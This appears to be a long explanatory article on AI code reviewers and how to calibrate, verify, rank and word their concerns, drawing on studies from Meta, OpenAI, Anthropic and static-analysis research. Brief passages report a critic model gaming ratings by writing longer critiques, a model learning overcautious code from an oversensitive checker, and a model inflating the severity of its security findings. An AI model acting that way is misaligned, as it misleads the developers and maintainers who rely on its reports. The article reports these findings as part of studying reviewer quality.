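| GPT-5.5 | 97.38% | 9.23% |

For their own system, Sentinel, the researchers trained a small open model on examples in which a stronger model, with access to the right answer, suggested what to check next. In one example, a review comment was about an unused import. The model being guided couldn't find the import in the old version of the file and was about to reject the comment. The stronger model directed it to the patch, which added the import.

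Every model accepted at least 85% of the comments, although only 64% were trustworthy. The instruction that missing evidence is not proof of an error probably contributed to this, because a model that finds no evidence either way will then tend to accept the comment.

Models also sometimes corrected a comment's mistake in their reasoning and then judged the corrected version. A human reader might do the same with "These imports are used", assuming the reviewer had left out "not". Pan and colleagues counted these mistakes as caught, so even the low figures in the table overstate the models' performance.

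A wrong review comment can seem plausible because much of it is true. The function exists, the line does roughly what the comment describes, and the kind of bug it reports is common. The mistake may be a single detail that a reviewer can disprove only by reading another file.

As a filter, Sentinel would remove 49 untrustworthy comments and only 3 trustworthy ones, but 81 of the 307 comments it accepts are wrong. It might do worse on an AI reviewer's own mistakes, because most of the wrong comments in the benchmark are artificial and Sentinel was trained on the same kinds of alterations.

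False claims that code is safe may be even more dangerous. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions with notes from a static analyser, some of them deliberately false. False notes that a safety check existed lowered models' detection rate for real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, and models often responded by looking for the check and finding it.

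This seems to conflict with CRJudgeBench, in which models accepted most of the false comments. But Liu and Gao's models only had to search one function to find the check, while a model judging a review comment may have to search a whole repository.

If a note in the kernel source says that all callers hold a reference, a model might accept this and drop its suspicion without opening the callers' files. Liu and Gao had a model check each note against the code in a separate request, then showed the refuted notes to the model doing the audit. This raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes were falsely reassuring. A second model gained only about half as much, and that gain could have been chance. Just telling models to treat the notes as claims to verify worked at first but failed on new data.

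### From 30% to 60%

The suspected use-after-free has a calibrated confidence of 30%, based on past outcomes. The reviewer now searches the repository and finds a caller that takes no reference to keep the object alive. The caller may still be safe for a reason the reviewer missed. For example, the driver might delete such objects only when it shuts down.

Suppose that similar searches in the past found such a caller for 70% of the real defects and 20% of the false suspicions. (These numbers are illustrative too.) The result is then 70/20 = 3.5 times likelier if the defect is real. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to update the odds:

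odds after the check = odds before the check × 3.5

A 30% chance is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 3.5 gives 1.5, or 60 to 40, so the confidence is now 60%. Counting cases gives the same answer, since of 100 such suspicions, 30 are real and 70 are false. The search finds an unsafe-looking caller for 21 of the real ones and 14 of the false ones, so 21 of those 35 suspicions, or 60%, are real.

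If the search had found no such caller, 9 real defects and 56 false suspicions would remain, and the confidence would fall to 14%. The search is therefore useful either way. Finding the caller doesn't change the severity, but the evidence is now a traced path, and a comment could name the caller.

Approval from a second model is much weaker evidence. In Pan and colleagues' results, GLM-5.3 accepted 98.69% of the trustworthy comments and 79.23% of the others, a ratio of only 1.25. If it did equally well on the original suspicion, its approval would raise the confidence from 30% to 35%, and a rejection would lower it to about 3%.

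As with voting, a second model's agreement adds nothing to the 60% if both models make the same mistake about the caller. A reviewer can therefore multiply the ratios from several checks only if their mistakes are independent.

### Tests that fail for the right reason

A reproducer is a test or input that triggers a suspected defect. It can be more convincing than any amount of code reading, but only if the defect causes the failure, because a mistake in the test can also make it fail.

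A reproducer is easier to check when someone has already fixed the bug, because it should fail on the original code and pass on the fixed code. *Echo* (2026) presents a system that writes reproducers from bug reports. A language model first checks whether the reproducer's output matches the reported bug. The system then runs the reproducer on both versions, and if the results don't fit the expected pattern, it sends the log back to the model for up to two more attempts.

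*Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (2025) shows that a failing test is often misleading. Google's agent produced a test that failed on the buggy code for 85% of bugs, but the test also passed on the fixed code for only 28% of bugs, compared with 10% for an earlier method. So about two thirds of the agent's failing tests did not isolate the bug, even though the agent had a report describing the problem.

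An AI reviewer usually has no fix to compare against. It can write one, but the same misunderstanding may affect both the fix and the test. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), agents wrote a test and a fix together. Both were wrong at once 1.87 times as often as they would have been if the mistakes were independent. In 80 of the 166 cases where the fix was wrong, the test still failed before the correct fix and passed after it, so a good test doesn't guarantee that the suggested fix is right.

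A proposed fix can still help expose a false alarm. The filter that Jin and Chen used to overturn rejections drops an objection if the original program and the fix both pass the tests and give the same outputs on extra generated inputs. But it will also drop a correct objection if none of the tests or extra inputs triggers the bug.

### Meta's catching tests

Most automated tests pass when they are written and are meant to fail if a later change breaks something. Meta calls these hardening tests. A catching test fails immediately on a proposed change. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates catching tests overnight for changes with a high risk of causing serious failures.

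The system compares each change with the version of the code before it. A catching test must pass on the old version and fail on the new one. In the more successful of two methods, the steps are:

1. A language model infers what the change is meant to do from its code, title and summary.
2. The model lists ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong.
3. For each risk, it creates a mutant, a copy of the old code with that fault deliberately inserted.
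4. It writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on the mutant.
5. The system runs the test on the proposed change and keeps it if it fails.

The simpler method treats the change itself as the mutant and looks for any test that tells it apart from the old code. Becker and colleagues call every test that passes before the change and fails after it a weak catch. It is a strong catch only if the change really contains a bug. They compared the two methods with ordinary test generators and with tests that happened to fail:

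| Method | Tests generated | Weak catches | Share of tests | Share of changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidental failures | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | Not measured |
| Hardening tests | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Hardening tests that cover new lines | 1,440 | 14 | 1.0% | Not measured |
| Hardening tests based on mutants | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Change treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
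| Inferred intention and risks | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

Inferring the intention produced weak catches for about twice as many changes as the best hardening method. But most weak catches are false alarms, because programmers change code to change what it does.

Meta therefore filters them in two ways, with fixed rules and with language models. Some rules look for signs of a bad test, such as a broken test runner or a requirement that a function be called a certain number of times. Others look for signs of a real bug, such as altered behaviour after a change meant only to tidy up the code. Three language models also read the test, its output, the change and the inferred intention, then rate how likely the failure is to reveal a bug.

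Meta cut the number of catches that people had to review by about 70% by discarding the lowest-rated ones. More than 98% of the catches that the models rated as false alarms were indeed false, but Becker and colleagues point out that this is easy to achieve when nearly every catch is false. They believe the filter lost no real bugs, but they can't be certain.

The team then chose the most promising catches and contacted 41 engineers about them. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. That is a precision of 19.5%, although with so few cases the true figure could be from about 10% to 34%. About four in five reports were false alarms, even after the system ran a test and people reviewed the result.

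The tests correctly showed that the behaviour had changed, but they couldn't show whether the author wanted it to, and descriptions of a change often leave out part of what was intended. Intent matters less for a use-after-free, because nobody wants a program to read freed memory. If a test reliably detected one in the kernel patch, there would be little doubt that the patch had a bug.

The false alarms at Meta took engineers little time, because the team didn't ask them to read the tests. It sent them a short message describing the change in behaviour, for example that an expression used to be true and was now false, and asked whether they expected this. Engineers could dismiss an intended change within a few minutes. They needed to look at the test only if the change surprised them.

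Becker and colleagues argue that a team can accept more false alarms when each is easier to dismiss. They would accept far more false alarms about a simple true-or-false change than about a change in the order of items in a large data structure, which takes much longer to check. Meta (2026) adds that the tests never become part of the code base, so nobody has to maintain them.

### Discarding what cannot be proved

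A team could try to avoid false alarms by telling its AI reviewer to discard every concern it can't prove. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check of this rule. The researchers tried to turn 1,313 human review comments into tests that fail on the submitted code and pass on the corrected version.

A language model judged that only 595 of the comments raised a specific problem that a test could verify. The researchers obtained working tests for 481 of these, or 37% of the original comments. They later kept 234 where a coding agent could fix the problem after reading the comment. Only 42 of the final tests run the code. The other 192 inspect its text or structure, so they can show that someone made the requested change but not that the original code misbehaved.

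Many of the discarded comments were thanks, questions or conversation, so the rule wouldn't lose 63% of the useful concerns. But Zhang and colleagues could see the corrected code when they wrote the tests, an advantage a reviewer wouldn't have.

Design faults are hard to prove because the code may do exactly what its author intended. In one of the benchmark's examples, a database field was limited to 200 characters, and a human reviewer asked for a field type with no limit because users might need more space. The test checks whether the new type appears in the code. Claude Code also pointed out that 200 characters might be too few, but its comment failed the test because it suggested a limit of 400. The reviewers disagreed only about the solution, and no test can settle which one is better.

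A hardware driver may fail only when its device responds late or returns an unusual value, and the reviewer probably doesn't have the device. It can simulate one, but the simulation may leave out the behaviour that causes the bug. Incomplete models also cause errors in analysers that don't run the code. Simplified models of other functions contributed to 21 of the 58 false alarms that Li and colleagues' system failed to remove.

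Race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of two tasks, may rarely appear in tests. Suppose one task releases a lock and then reads an object, and in one run out of 100,000 another task deletes the object in between. A thousand runs would have about a 1% chance of triggering this use-after-free, and reaching 95% would take roughly 300,000 runs. A tester can improve the odds by adding a delay between releasing the lock and reading the object, but the test still has to start another task that deletes the object.

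Automatic filters can make this worse. A team that discards tests with inconsistent results will discard most tests that expose a race. Jin and Chen's filter would probably drop the concern too, because a version of the function that keeps the object alive would give the same results as the original in almost every run.

So the meaning of a failed attempt to reproduce a bug depends on how likely the test was to expose it. Suppose that the reviewer writes a test after raising its confidence to 60%, and the test finds nothing. If sound code never fails the test, Bayes' rule gives:

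| Chance that the test would expose a real defect | Confidence after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 13% |
| 28%, the success rate of Google's agent | 52% |
| 1%, as in the race condition example | 60% |

Discarding unproved concerns is reasonable in the first case. A reviewer that suspects a function returns the wrong answer for an empty list can run it on one, and has little reason to report the concern if the answer is right. For the kernel patch, the same rule would discard a serious concern that is more likely than not to be real, because a test failed to confirm it, even though the test had almost no chance of doing so.

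## Choosing which concerns to show

After an AI reviewer checks its suspicions, it will have proved some and ruled out others, but many will remain uncertain. It can't show them all, because developers have limited time and false alarms make them less willing to read the next comment. People who work on static analysers call the task of sorting such concerns "triage", and they were trying to automate it long before language models could review code.

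### Z-ranking

Ted Kremenek and Dawson Engler of Stanford University introduced z-ranking in 2003. It sorts an analyser's error reports so that the most likely bugs come first. The basic idea, according to Engler's web page, is that when an analyser interprets the code correctly, most of its checks succeed and only a few fail. When it gets something wrong, it tends to report many errors and have few successful checks.

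Suppose an analyser checks that code releases every lock it takes. Z-ranking then works like this:

1. The analyser records the checks that succeed as well as those that fail.
2. It groups the checks that depend on the same decision, such as the decision that a particular function takes a lock.
3. It scores each group by how far its success rate is above or below an expected rate, allowing for the number of checks.
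4. It lists the error reports from the highest-scoring groups first.

The score is a standard statistic called *z*:

*z* = (*s*/*n* − *e*) / √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of checks in the group, *s* is the number that succeeded and *e* is the expected success rate. These illustrative groups use an expected rate of 90%:

| Checks that succeeded | Checks that failed | Success rate | *z* |
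|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99% | 3.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 95% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 20 | 9% | −12.6 |

The single failure in the top row is probably a real bug, because the code handles the lock correctly in 99 other places. The 20 failures in the bottom row probably have one cause, such as a function that releases the lock in a way the analyser doesn't recognise. The middle row has nearly the same success rate as the top one, but it scores lower because 20 checks are weaker evidence than 100.

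An AI reviewer could reason the same way about the kernel patch. If 40 callers hold a reference and one doesn't, that one probably has a bug. If none of the 41 seems to hold a reference, the reviewer has probably missed how this part of the kernel keeps objects alive.

But programmers repeat their mistakes too. *Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking* (Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2004) describes a Linux rule that, while interrupts are off, code must not call functions that may have to wait. Programmers who didn't know the rule broke it 17 times in one routine, 23 times in another and 28 times in a third. A method that treats many failures as a sign of a bad analysis could put all of those real bugs at the bottom of the list.

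### Learning from each report

Z-ranking sorts the list once. Kremenek, Ashcraft and their colleagues wanted the order to change as the user worked through it. They examined reports from Linux and from a large commercial system, and found that reports in the same function were usually all real or all false:

| Chance that a report is a real bug | Linux | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|
| Before the user has inspected any others | 65% | 52% |
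| After another report in the function proves real | 91% | 94% |
| After another report in the function proves false | 22% | 28% |

The Feedback-Rank program updates these probabilities after every inspection and uses them to choose the next report. On average, users saw two to eight times fewer false positives than they would have in a random order, though a random order is a weak baseline. Only 35% of the reports shared a function with another report. Grouping by file covered at least 70%, but those groups were more mixed.

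An AI reviewer can learn from an author's reply in the same way. If the author explains that a driver deletes its objects only when it shuts down, the reviewer can lower its confidence in every other use-after-free suspicion about that driver instead of asking again.

Also, a success rate measured on one codebase may not hold for another. Reports of code using freed memory were right 14 times out of 20 in Linux, but only 17 times out of 44 in the commercial system.

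### Predicting which warnings developers will fix

Other researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a warning was "actionable", meaning that a developer would fix it. In *Prioritizing warnings by analyzing software history*, Kim and Ernst (2007) proposed a simple version that ranks categories of warning by how quickly developers resolved them in the past. Later classifiers combined many features, such as the age of the file, the number of lines recently added to it and the type of warning. Wang and colleagues compared 116 features and selected the 23 most useful, which became known as the Golden Features. Studies that used them on FindBugs warnings reported precision of up to 98% and recall of up to 96%.

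These results were wrong. In *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, Kang, Aw and Lo (2022) reproduced them, investigated why they were so good, and found two errors in the experiments.

Five of the features measured how many warnings of the same type, or in the same part of the code, were actionable. The earlier researchers calculated them from labels based on what happened to the code up to two years later. These included the label of the warning that the classifier was supposed to judge, so its input contained information about the answer, a problem called data leakage.

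Most of the warnings in the test set were also in the training set. When Kang and colleagues removed the duplicates, the test set shrank from 15,695 warnings to 2,615. With the duplicates left in, a program that just looked up a matching warning and copied its label did nearly as well as the classifier.

They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

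| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Golden Features, as in the earlier studies | 0.88 |
| Without the five leaked features | 0.38 |
| Without the leaked features or the duplicates | 0.31 |
| Without duplicates, with the five features recalculated from past data | 0.38 |
| Calling every warning actionable | 0.43 |

So in a realistic test, the classifier did worse than using no classifier. Its ranking was still slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.59.

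Many labels were also faulty. The earlier studies had called a warning actionable if it had disappeared two years later and its file still existed. Kang and colleagues checked 1,357 of these warnings by hand. They judged only 49% to be actionable and 13% to be false alarms, and couldn't decide on the other 38%. One FindBugs warning, about an inefficient way of creating a number, had disappeared because developers changed what that part of the program did. The labels also depended on the length of the interval. When it was four years instead of two, the average share of warnings labeled actionable rose from 40% to 54%.

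Accurate labels wouldn't solve every problem, because developers don't always fix the most important bugs first. Guo and Engler found in *Linux Kernel Developer Responses to Static Analysis Bug Reports* that kernel developers dealt with easy bugs first and put off difficult ones that might be critical. A classifier trained on their behaviour would learn to do the same and might rank a use-after-free below a missing check that takes one line to fix.

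Language-model filters such as those in the Tencent study read the code itself, so they depend less on features of this kind. But a team that tunes a filter on its own past comments can easily repeat these errors. The team should test the filter on pull requests newer than all the tuning data, and compare the results with showing every comment.

### When a concern is worth showing

Ranking puts the concerns in order but doesn't determine where to stop. For that, a team has to compare what a comment is likely to save with what it is likely to cost. Let

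- *p* be the reviewer's calibrated confidence in the concern,
- *b* be the time saved if the defect is real and the author fixes it now,
- *c* be the time it takes to read and check the comment, and
- *t* be the value of the attention that later comments lose if this one is false.

The comment is worth showing if

*p* × *b* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *t*

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives a threshold:

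*p* > (*c* + *t*) / (*b* + *t*)

Suppose a real defect takes 5 hours to track down later, a comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false report leads to 2 hours of lost attention later. The threshold is then 130 minutes divided by 420, or about 31%. Most of that comes from alert fatigue, because if false reports did no harm beyond the reading time, the threshold would be 10 divided by 300, or about 3%.

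With these numbers, the use-after-free suspicion at 30% is just below the threshold, and showing it would lose about 4 minutes on average. That loss is too small to settle the decision, because a success rate based on 100 past claims could easily be off by 10 points, so it makes more sense to check the suspicion first. The search for an unsafe caller, described earlier, raises the confidence to 60% in 35 cases out of 100, and showing the concern then saves about 122 minutes. In the other 65 cases, the confidence falls to 14% and the reviewer stays silent. On average, the search therefore saves about 43 minutes of developers' time per suspicion (0.35 × 122). By the same calculation, asking the second model saves only about 14 minutes.

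Checks are most valuable for concerns near the threshold, like this one. The reviewer can skip a check if no result would change whether it shows the concern, unless the check would help the author understand the problem.

*b* depends on what would happen without the comment. If a test would catch the defect ten minutes later, the comment saves little time, even if the defect would have been disastrous in production. The author may also ignore a correct comment. If authors fix only 70% of the real defects they read about, as with Infer, the average saving falls from 5 hours to 3.5 and the threshold rises to 39%.

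### Severity and the threshold

The more harm a defect would do, the larger *b* is and the lower the threshold. With 10 minutes of reading time, the thresholds are:

| Time saved by catching the defect | False report costs no later attention | Costs 30 minutes | Costs 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| 5 hours | 3% | 12% | 31% |
| 50 hours | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4% |

If the suspected use-after-free could let an attacker take over the machine, 50 hours might be a low estimate of the damage. The reviewer should then report the concern even when the search has found no unsafe caller and the probability is only 14%.

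A trivial concern may not be worth showing at any confidence. If fixing a typo in a code comment saves the team 5 minutes but reading the concern takes 10, the confidence threshold for showing it is above 100%.

A reviewer should therefore sort concerns by expected value, not by confidence alone. The payment routine has a 20% chance of charging customers twice. If catching that defect would save 50 hours and *t* is 2 hours, showing the concern gains about 8 hours on average. A log message that is 99% certain to print the wrong thing might waste 20 minutes of someone's time, so reporting it gains about 9 minutes.

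Under this rule, a reviewer that overestimates the harm by a factor of ten will lower its threshold from 31% to 4% and post many comments that aren't worth reading.

### Why the loss of attention is hard to measure

A team can time how long people take to read comments and look up how long past bugs took to fix. Lost attention is harder to observe because it takes the form of later comments that developers skim or skip, most of which would have made no difference anyway. The loss also depends on what the developer has already seen. According to Coverity, a false report among the first three does far more damage than one that follows months of good reports.

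The simple model from earlier, in which developers act on a share of reports equal to the precision, gives a rough check on the 2 hours assumed above. The stricter reviewer made 10 true reports and 5 false ones, which led to 6.67 fixes. One more false report would reduce that to 10²/16 = 6.25 fixes. At 5 hours per fix, the loss of 0.42 fixes comes to about 2.1 hours.

With the original reviewer, which made 16 true reports and 49 false ones, the team would lose only 18 minutes from another false report, because developers already ignore most of what the reviewer posts. With that figure, the formula gives a threshold of about 9%. So a team that measures the loss while its reviewer is noisy will conclude that false alarms do little harm, and the reviewer will stay noisy. The team would have to remove many weak comments at once and wait for developers' trust to recover before it could measure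 the value of their attention.

A randomised trial could measure the loss more directly. The team would show extra low-confidence comments to one group of developers but not another, then compare how the two groups later respond to real defects. But real defects are rare, so the trial would have to run for a long time, and the first group would have a worse reviewer throughout.

### A fixed number of comments

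A team can limit the reviewer to, say, three comments per change. This caps reading time, and the reviewer only has to rank its concerns well, not give calibrated confidence in each one. But the limit stays the same however many problems a change has.

Suppose a reviewer has three concerns about one change, with confidences of 12%, 8% and 5%, and five about another, with confidences of 80%, 70%, 65%, 60% and 50%. All the suspected defects are equally serious. If the reviewer can show at most three concerns per change, it will show six, including all three weak ones, and on average 2.4 of the six will be real. If it instead shows every concern above a 31% threshold, it will show only the five strong ones, of which 3.25 will be real on average.

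A limit works better when combined with a threshold. The reviewer shows at most three concerns, all of which must meet the threshold, and offers the rest on request. This protects an author who submits a very bad change from a long list of comments. They would probably rewrite much of the change after the first three anyway.

### How OpenAI chooses

OpenAI uses almost the same rule for the code reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) subtracts the cost of human verification and the expected cost of a false alarm from the expected saving. It gives no values for these costs and calls the balance OpenAI chose "an opinionated guess".

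They argue mainly that people stop using a safety measure that is slow or noisy, however good it is technically. They therefore accepted slightly lower recall to gain developers' trust, and tried to raise recall only where this didn't make the comments less reliable. They also note that a correct comment can have negative value, for example if it reports a typo in someone's personal research notebook.

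Teams can adjust how many uncertain concerns a reviewer reports by writing their own instructions for a repository. OpenAI tested instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible, and the model's precision and recall changed accordingly. A team could therefore ask the reviewer to report more of its uncertain concerns about login code than about internal scripts.

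For checks used while training a model to write code, OpenAI reverses its priorities and tries to catch as many mistakes as possible. No developer reads those reports, so false alarms don't distract anyone. They can still do harm, because a model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive checker may start writing overcautious code. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat training the developer-facing reviewer as a separate task.

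OpenAI had faced this trade-off before with CriticGPT, a model that criticised code written by ChatGPT. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and rated the critiques from 1 to 7. They separately rated whether a critique caught the inserted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, and whether it included invented bugs or nitpicks. The ratings for invented bugs and nitpicks were necessary because a model could raise its ratings for the bug and for coverage just by writing a longer critique that made more points.

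OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* describes a search procedure that used a reward model to score critiques and find longer, more thorough ones. By adjusting the search, the researchers could choose how many invented problems to accept in return for catching more bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases, partly because CriticGPT's contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems. Trębacz and colleagues say this work was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use.

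### Anthropic's cut-off of 80

Anthropic's code review plugin for its coding agent gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100 and, by default, posts only those that score 80 or more, according to the company's page about the plugin, *Code Review*. Users can change the cut-off. The findings come from five reviewers that examine each pull request in parallel. One looks for bugs, and the others compare the change with the project's written instructions, its history, comments on earlier pull requests and the comments in the code.

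If the score were a probability, a threshold of 80% would be very strict. With the figures used above, it would be right for defects that take about 43 minutes to fix later, not 5 hours. That may be reasonable for ordinary bugs, but there is no claim on the page that 80% of findings scored 80 are real. A team using the plugin would have to check a sample of findings on both sides of the threshold to learn how often findings with scores near 80 are real in its own code.

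A single cut-off also ignores severity. The plugin would withhold a use-after-free with a score of 60 and post a misleading variable name with a score of 95. (Google's 10% limit for Tricorder has the same drawback, since it applies equally to checks for serious and trivial problems.)

In Anthropic's newer review service, described in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, agents look for bugs, verify them to remove false positives and rank the rest by severity. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* recommends that teams use a file called REVIEW.md to define which findings are important, which are nitpicks and what to skip. The findings don't block a merge by default, so a false one does less harm.

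### The case for high recall in security

Most of the harm from a security flaw falls on the people who use the software, so a team that measures harm only in its developers' hours will set *b* too low and the threshold too high. Attackers can also run similar models on the same code. For someone trying to break into a valuable system, it can be worth checking 20 false leads for each real flaw, so a concern that the reviewer withholds as too weak may still be useful to them.

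Some teams also need evidence that a certain kind of defect is absent. *Measuring the Value of Static Analysis Tool Deployments* (2023), a white paper from the analyser vendor GrammaTech, explains that a sound analysis of a sound model has no false negatives. "Sound" means that the model covers everything the program could do. Hiding the least likely warnings would remove this guarantee. An AI reviewer can't give this guarantee, so a team that needs it should also run a sound analyser and expect to read its false alarms.

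Readers still have to be able to handle the false alarms that come with high recall. At a 4% threshold, a concern that barely qualifies has a 1 in 25 chance of being real. One solution is to send weaker concerns to specialists, as Facebook does with some security findings, so that these concerns don't distract every author.

Another solution is to let recipients choose whether to receive unreviewed reports. Anthropic normally has people review the security flaws its models find before it reports them to open-source projects. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* offers projects a faster service that sends them the model's reports without human review. The service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The maintainers who run a project know best how much time they have, so it is sensible to leave this choice to them.

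### More flaws than maintainers can fix

Even correct reports can exceed the time available. Anthropic has been scanning open-source software for security flaws, partly through Project Glasswing, a programme it started in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, along with a ledger of individual findings. On 2 November 2026 they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
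| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but maintainers had patched only about 12% of the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them.

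Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 that maintainers had received. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the dashboard's count of 629 is higher because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they didn't answer the report, while Garrity counted only ledger entries with the status "fixed".

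Part of the backlog is new. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), more than 4,600 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appeared after 8 September, and maintainers can't fix thousands of flaws in eight weeks. But only 15 more entries were marked as fixed in that time. These flaws are also in existing code, like those on Infer's overnight list, and Facebook's developers fixed almost none of the flaws on that list.

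Some of the reports are also false alarms. The 94.2% covers only the findings the firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted as published, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but low-severity, and nine were awaiting a decision.

But most of the confirmed findings can't be false alarms, so a higher confidence threshold would help little with those. If a maintainer has time to fix five flaws a month, a sixth report is useful only if it describes a worse flaw than one of those five. The benefit *b* is then the difference in harm between that flaw and the one it displaces, which may be small or zero. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says its teams consider both the severity of the findings and the maintainers' existing workload when contacting them.

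This works only if the severity ratings are realistic. Cornelißen mentions an analysis, cited by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When about nine in ten reports are rated critical or high, maintainers have to work out for themselves which to fix first.

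## Wording a graded concern

When an AI reviewer shows an uncertain concern, its comment has to make the uncertainty clear. The simplest way is to add a grade, such as "possible", "probable" or "confirmed", so that developers can start with the strongest concerns. But grades help only if people respond differently to different grades. Psychologists have tested this with alarms, and hospitals have experience with graded warnings about medicines.

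### Alarms with several levels

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed an alarm that indicates how likely a problem is, rather than only being on or off. Their experiment had just four participants, and the likelihood grades helped only when participants were busy.

In 2014, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested the idea on 44 students, who played the part of control room operators at a chemical plant. They had to order chemicals, which involved some subtraction, while a monitoring system checked 100 containers of the finished product, 30 of them faulty. After each alert they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, and they couldn't look inside. The system raised 68 alerts for every group, but graded them differently:

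| Group | Message about the product's molecular weight | Alerts | Share that were true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | "too high" | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | "too high" | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | "potentially too high" | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | "too high" | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | "probably too high" | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | "potentially too high" | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The groups with grades made fewer unnecessary repairs, and the group with three levels made the fewest wrong decisions overall. But grades did not significantly reduce the number of faulty containers that people missed. The researchers had also told everyone how often each level was right. An AI reviewer can offer the same information only if its team has measured it.

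In an earlier experiment, two of the same researchers let half of the 60 participants inspect a container before deciding, much as a developer can check a comment against the code. Participants with ungraded alarms inspected the container for 92% of the alarms. Those with two levels inspected it for 92% of the weaker warnings but 37% of the stronger alarms, and acted on the other 63% at once. Their decisions were no more accurate, but they got more of their other work done. Inspecting a container was easy and always gave a clear answer, whereas tracing the callers of a kernel function is slow and may not give one.

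The group with three levels answered only one of the 34 weakest warnings, treating that level almost as if it were no warning at all. The researchers later tested this with another 60 people, some of whom had an on/off alarm that sounded only for what had been the top two levels. About 69% of these alarms were true, and participants answered all of them. This group missed the fewest faulty containers, even though its alarm failed to sound for more of them than any other system's. The top two levels cover about 23 of the 30 faulty containers, whereas someone who answers 38 of 68 ungraded alerts at random will repair about 16. The researchers concluded that where people can't check alarms, a stricter threshold works better than extra levels.

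The reviewer in the 1,000-function example faces a similar choice. Of its 65 reports, 15 have a 67% chance of being right and 50 have a 12% chance. Suppose that it labels the two groups, and developers act on a share of each group equal to its precision:

| Reviewer | Reports shown | Defects fixed | False reports acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grades | 65 | 3.9 | 12.1 |
| Two grades | 65 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
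| Strong reports only | 15 | 6.7 | 3.3 |

Grading nearly doubles the number of fixes. But compared with showing only the strong reports, it adds less than one fix and gives developers 50 more comments to read, which takes more than eight hours at 10 minutes each. An AI reviewer that grades its concerns therefore still needs a threshold for which ones to show.

In the alarm experiments, every missed fault carried the same point penalty. The harm from code defects varies widely, so a reviewer may be right to show a use-after-free that has only a 14% chance of being real. If it files that concern under "low confidence", developers will probably treat it like the 34 weakest warnings. The comment should start with the harm the defect could do.

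### Severity levels in hospital software

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact, and usually grades the interactions by severity. In January 2014, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore stopped showing alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after. These figures cover orders that triggered a single alert:

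| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Alerts that led the doctor to cancel the order | 398 | 175 |
| Share | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The share of alerts that doctors accepted nearly doubled, but their behaviour may not have changed. If they had always accepted 3.9% of the severe alerts and 1.5% of the intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would produce the same figures. The researchers couldn't rule this out, because their earlier data didn't separate the two kinds. Doctors also paid no more attention to other alerts, accepting 7.7% of warnings about duplicate prescriptions both before and after the change.

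The hospital's alerts all used the same font and colour, and doctors had to click a "Details" button to see how serious an interaction was. The researchers mention studies at other hospitals in which doctors accepted more alerts when the most critical ones interrupted them more forcefully.

Labeling an alert severe isn't enough if most alerts with that label are irrelevant. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where drug interaction software gave 38,409 "very severe" alerts in about three years. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them and were probably right in most cases, since pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2%. The software didn't use facts about individual patients, such as heart rhythm measurements.

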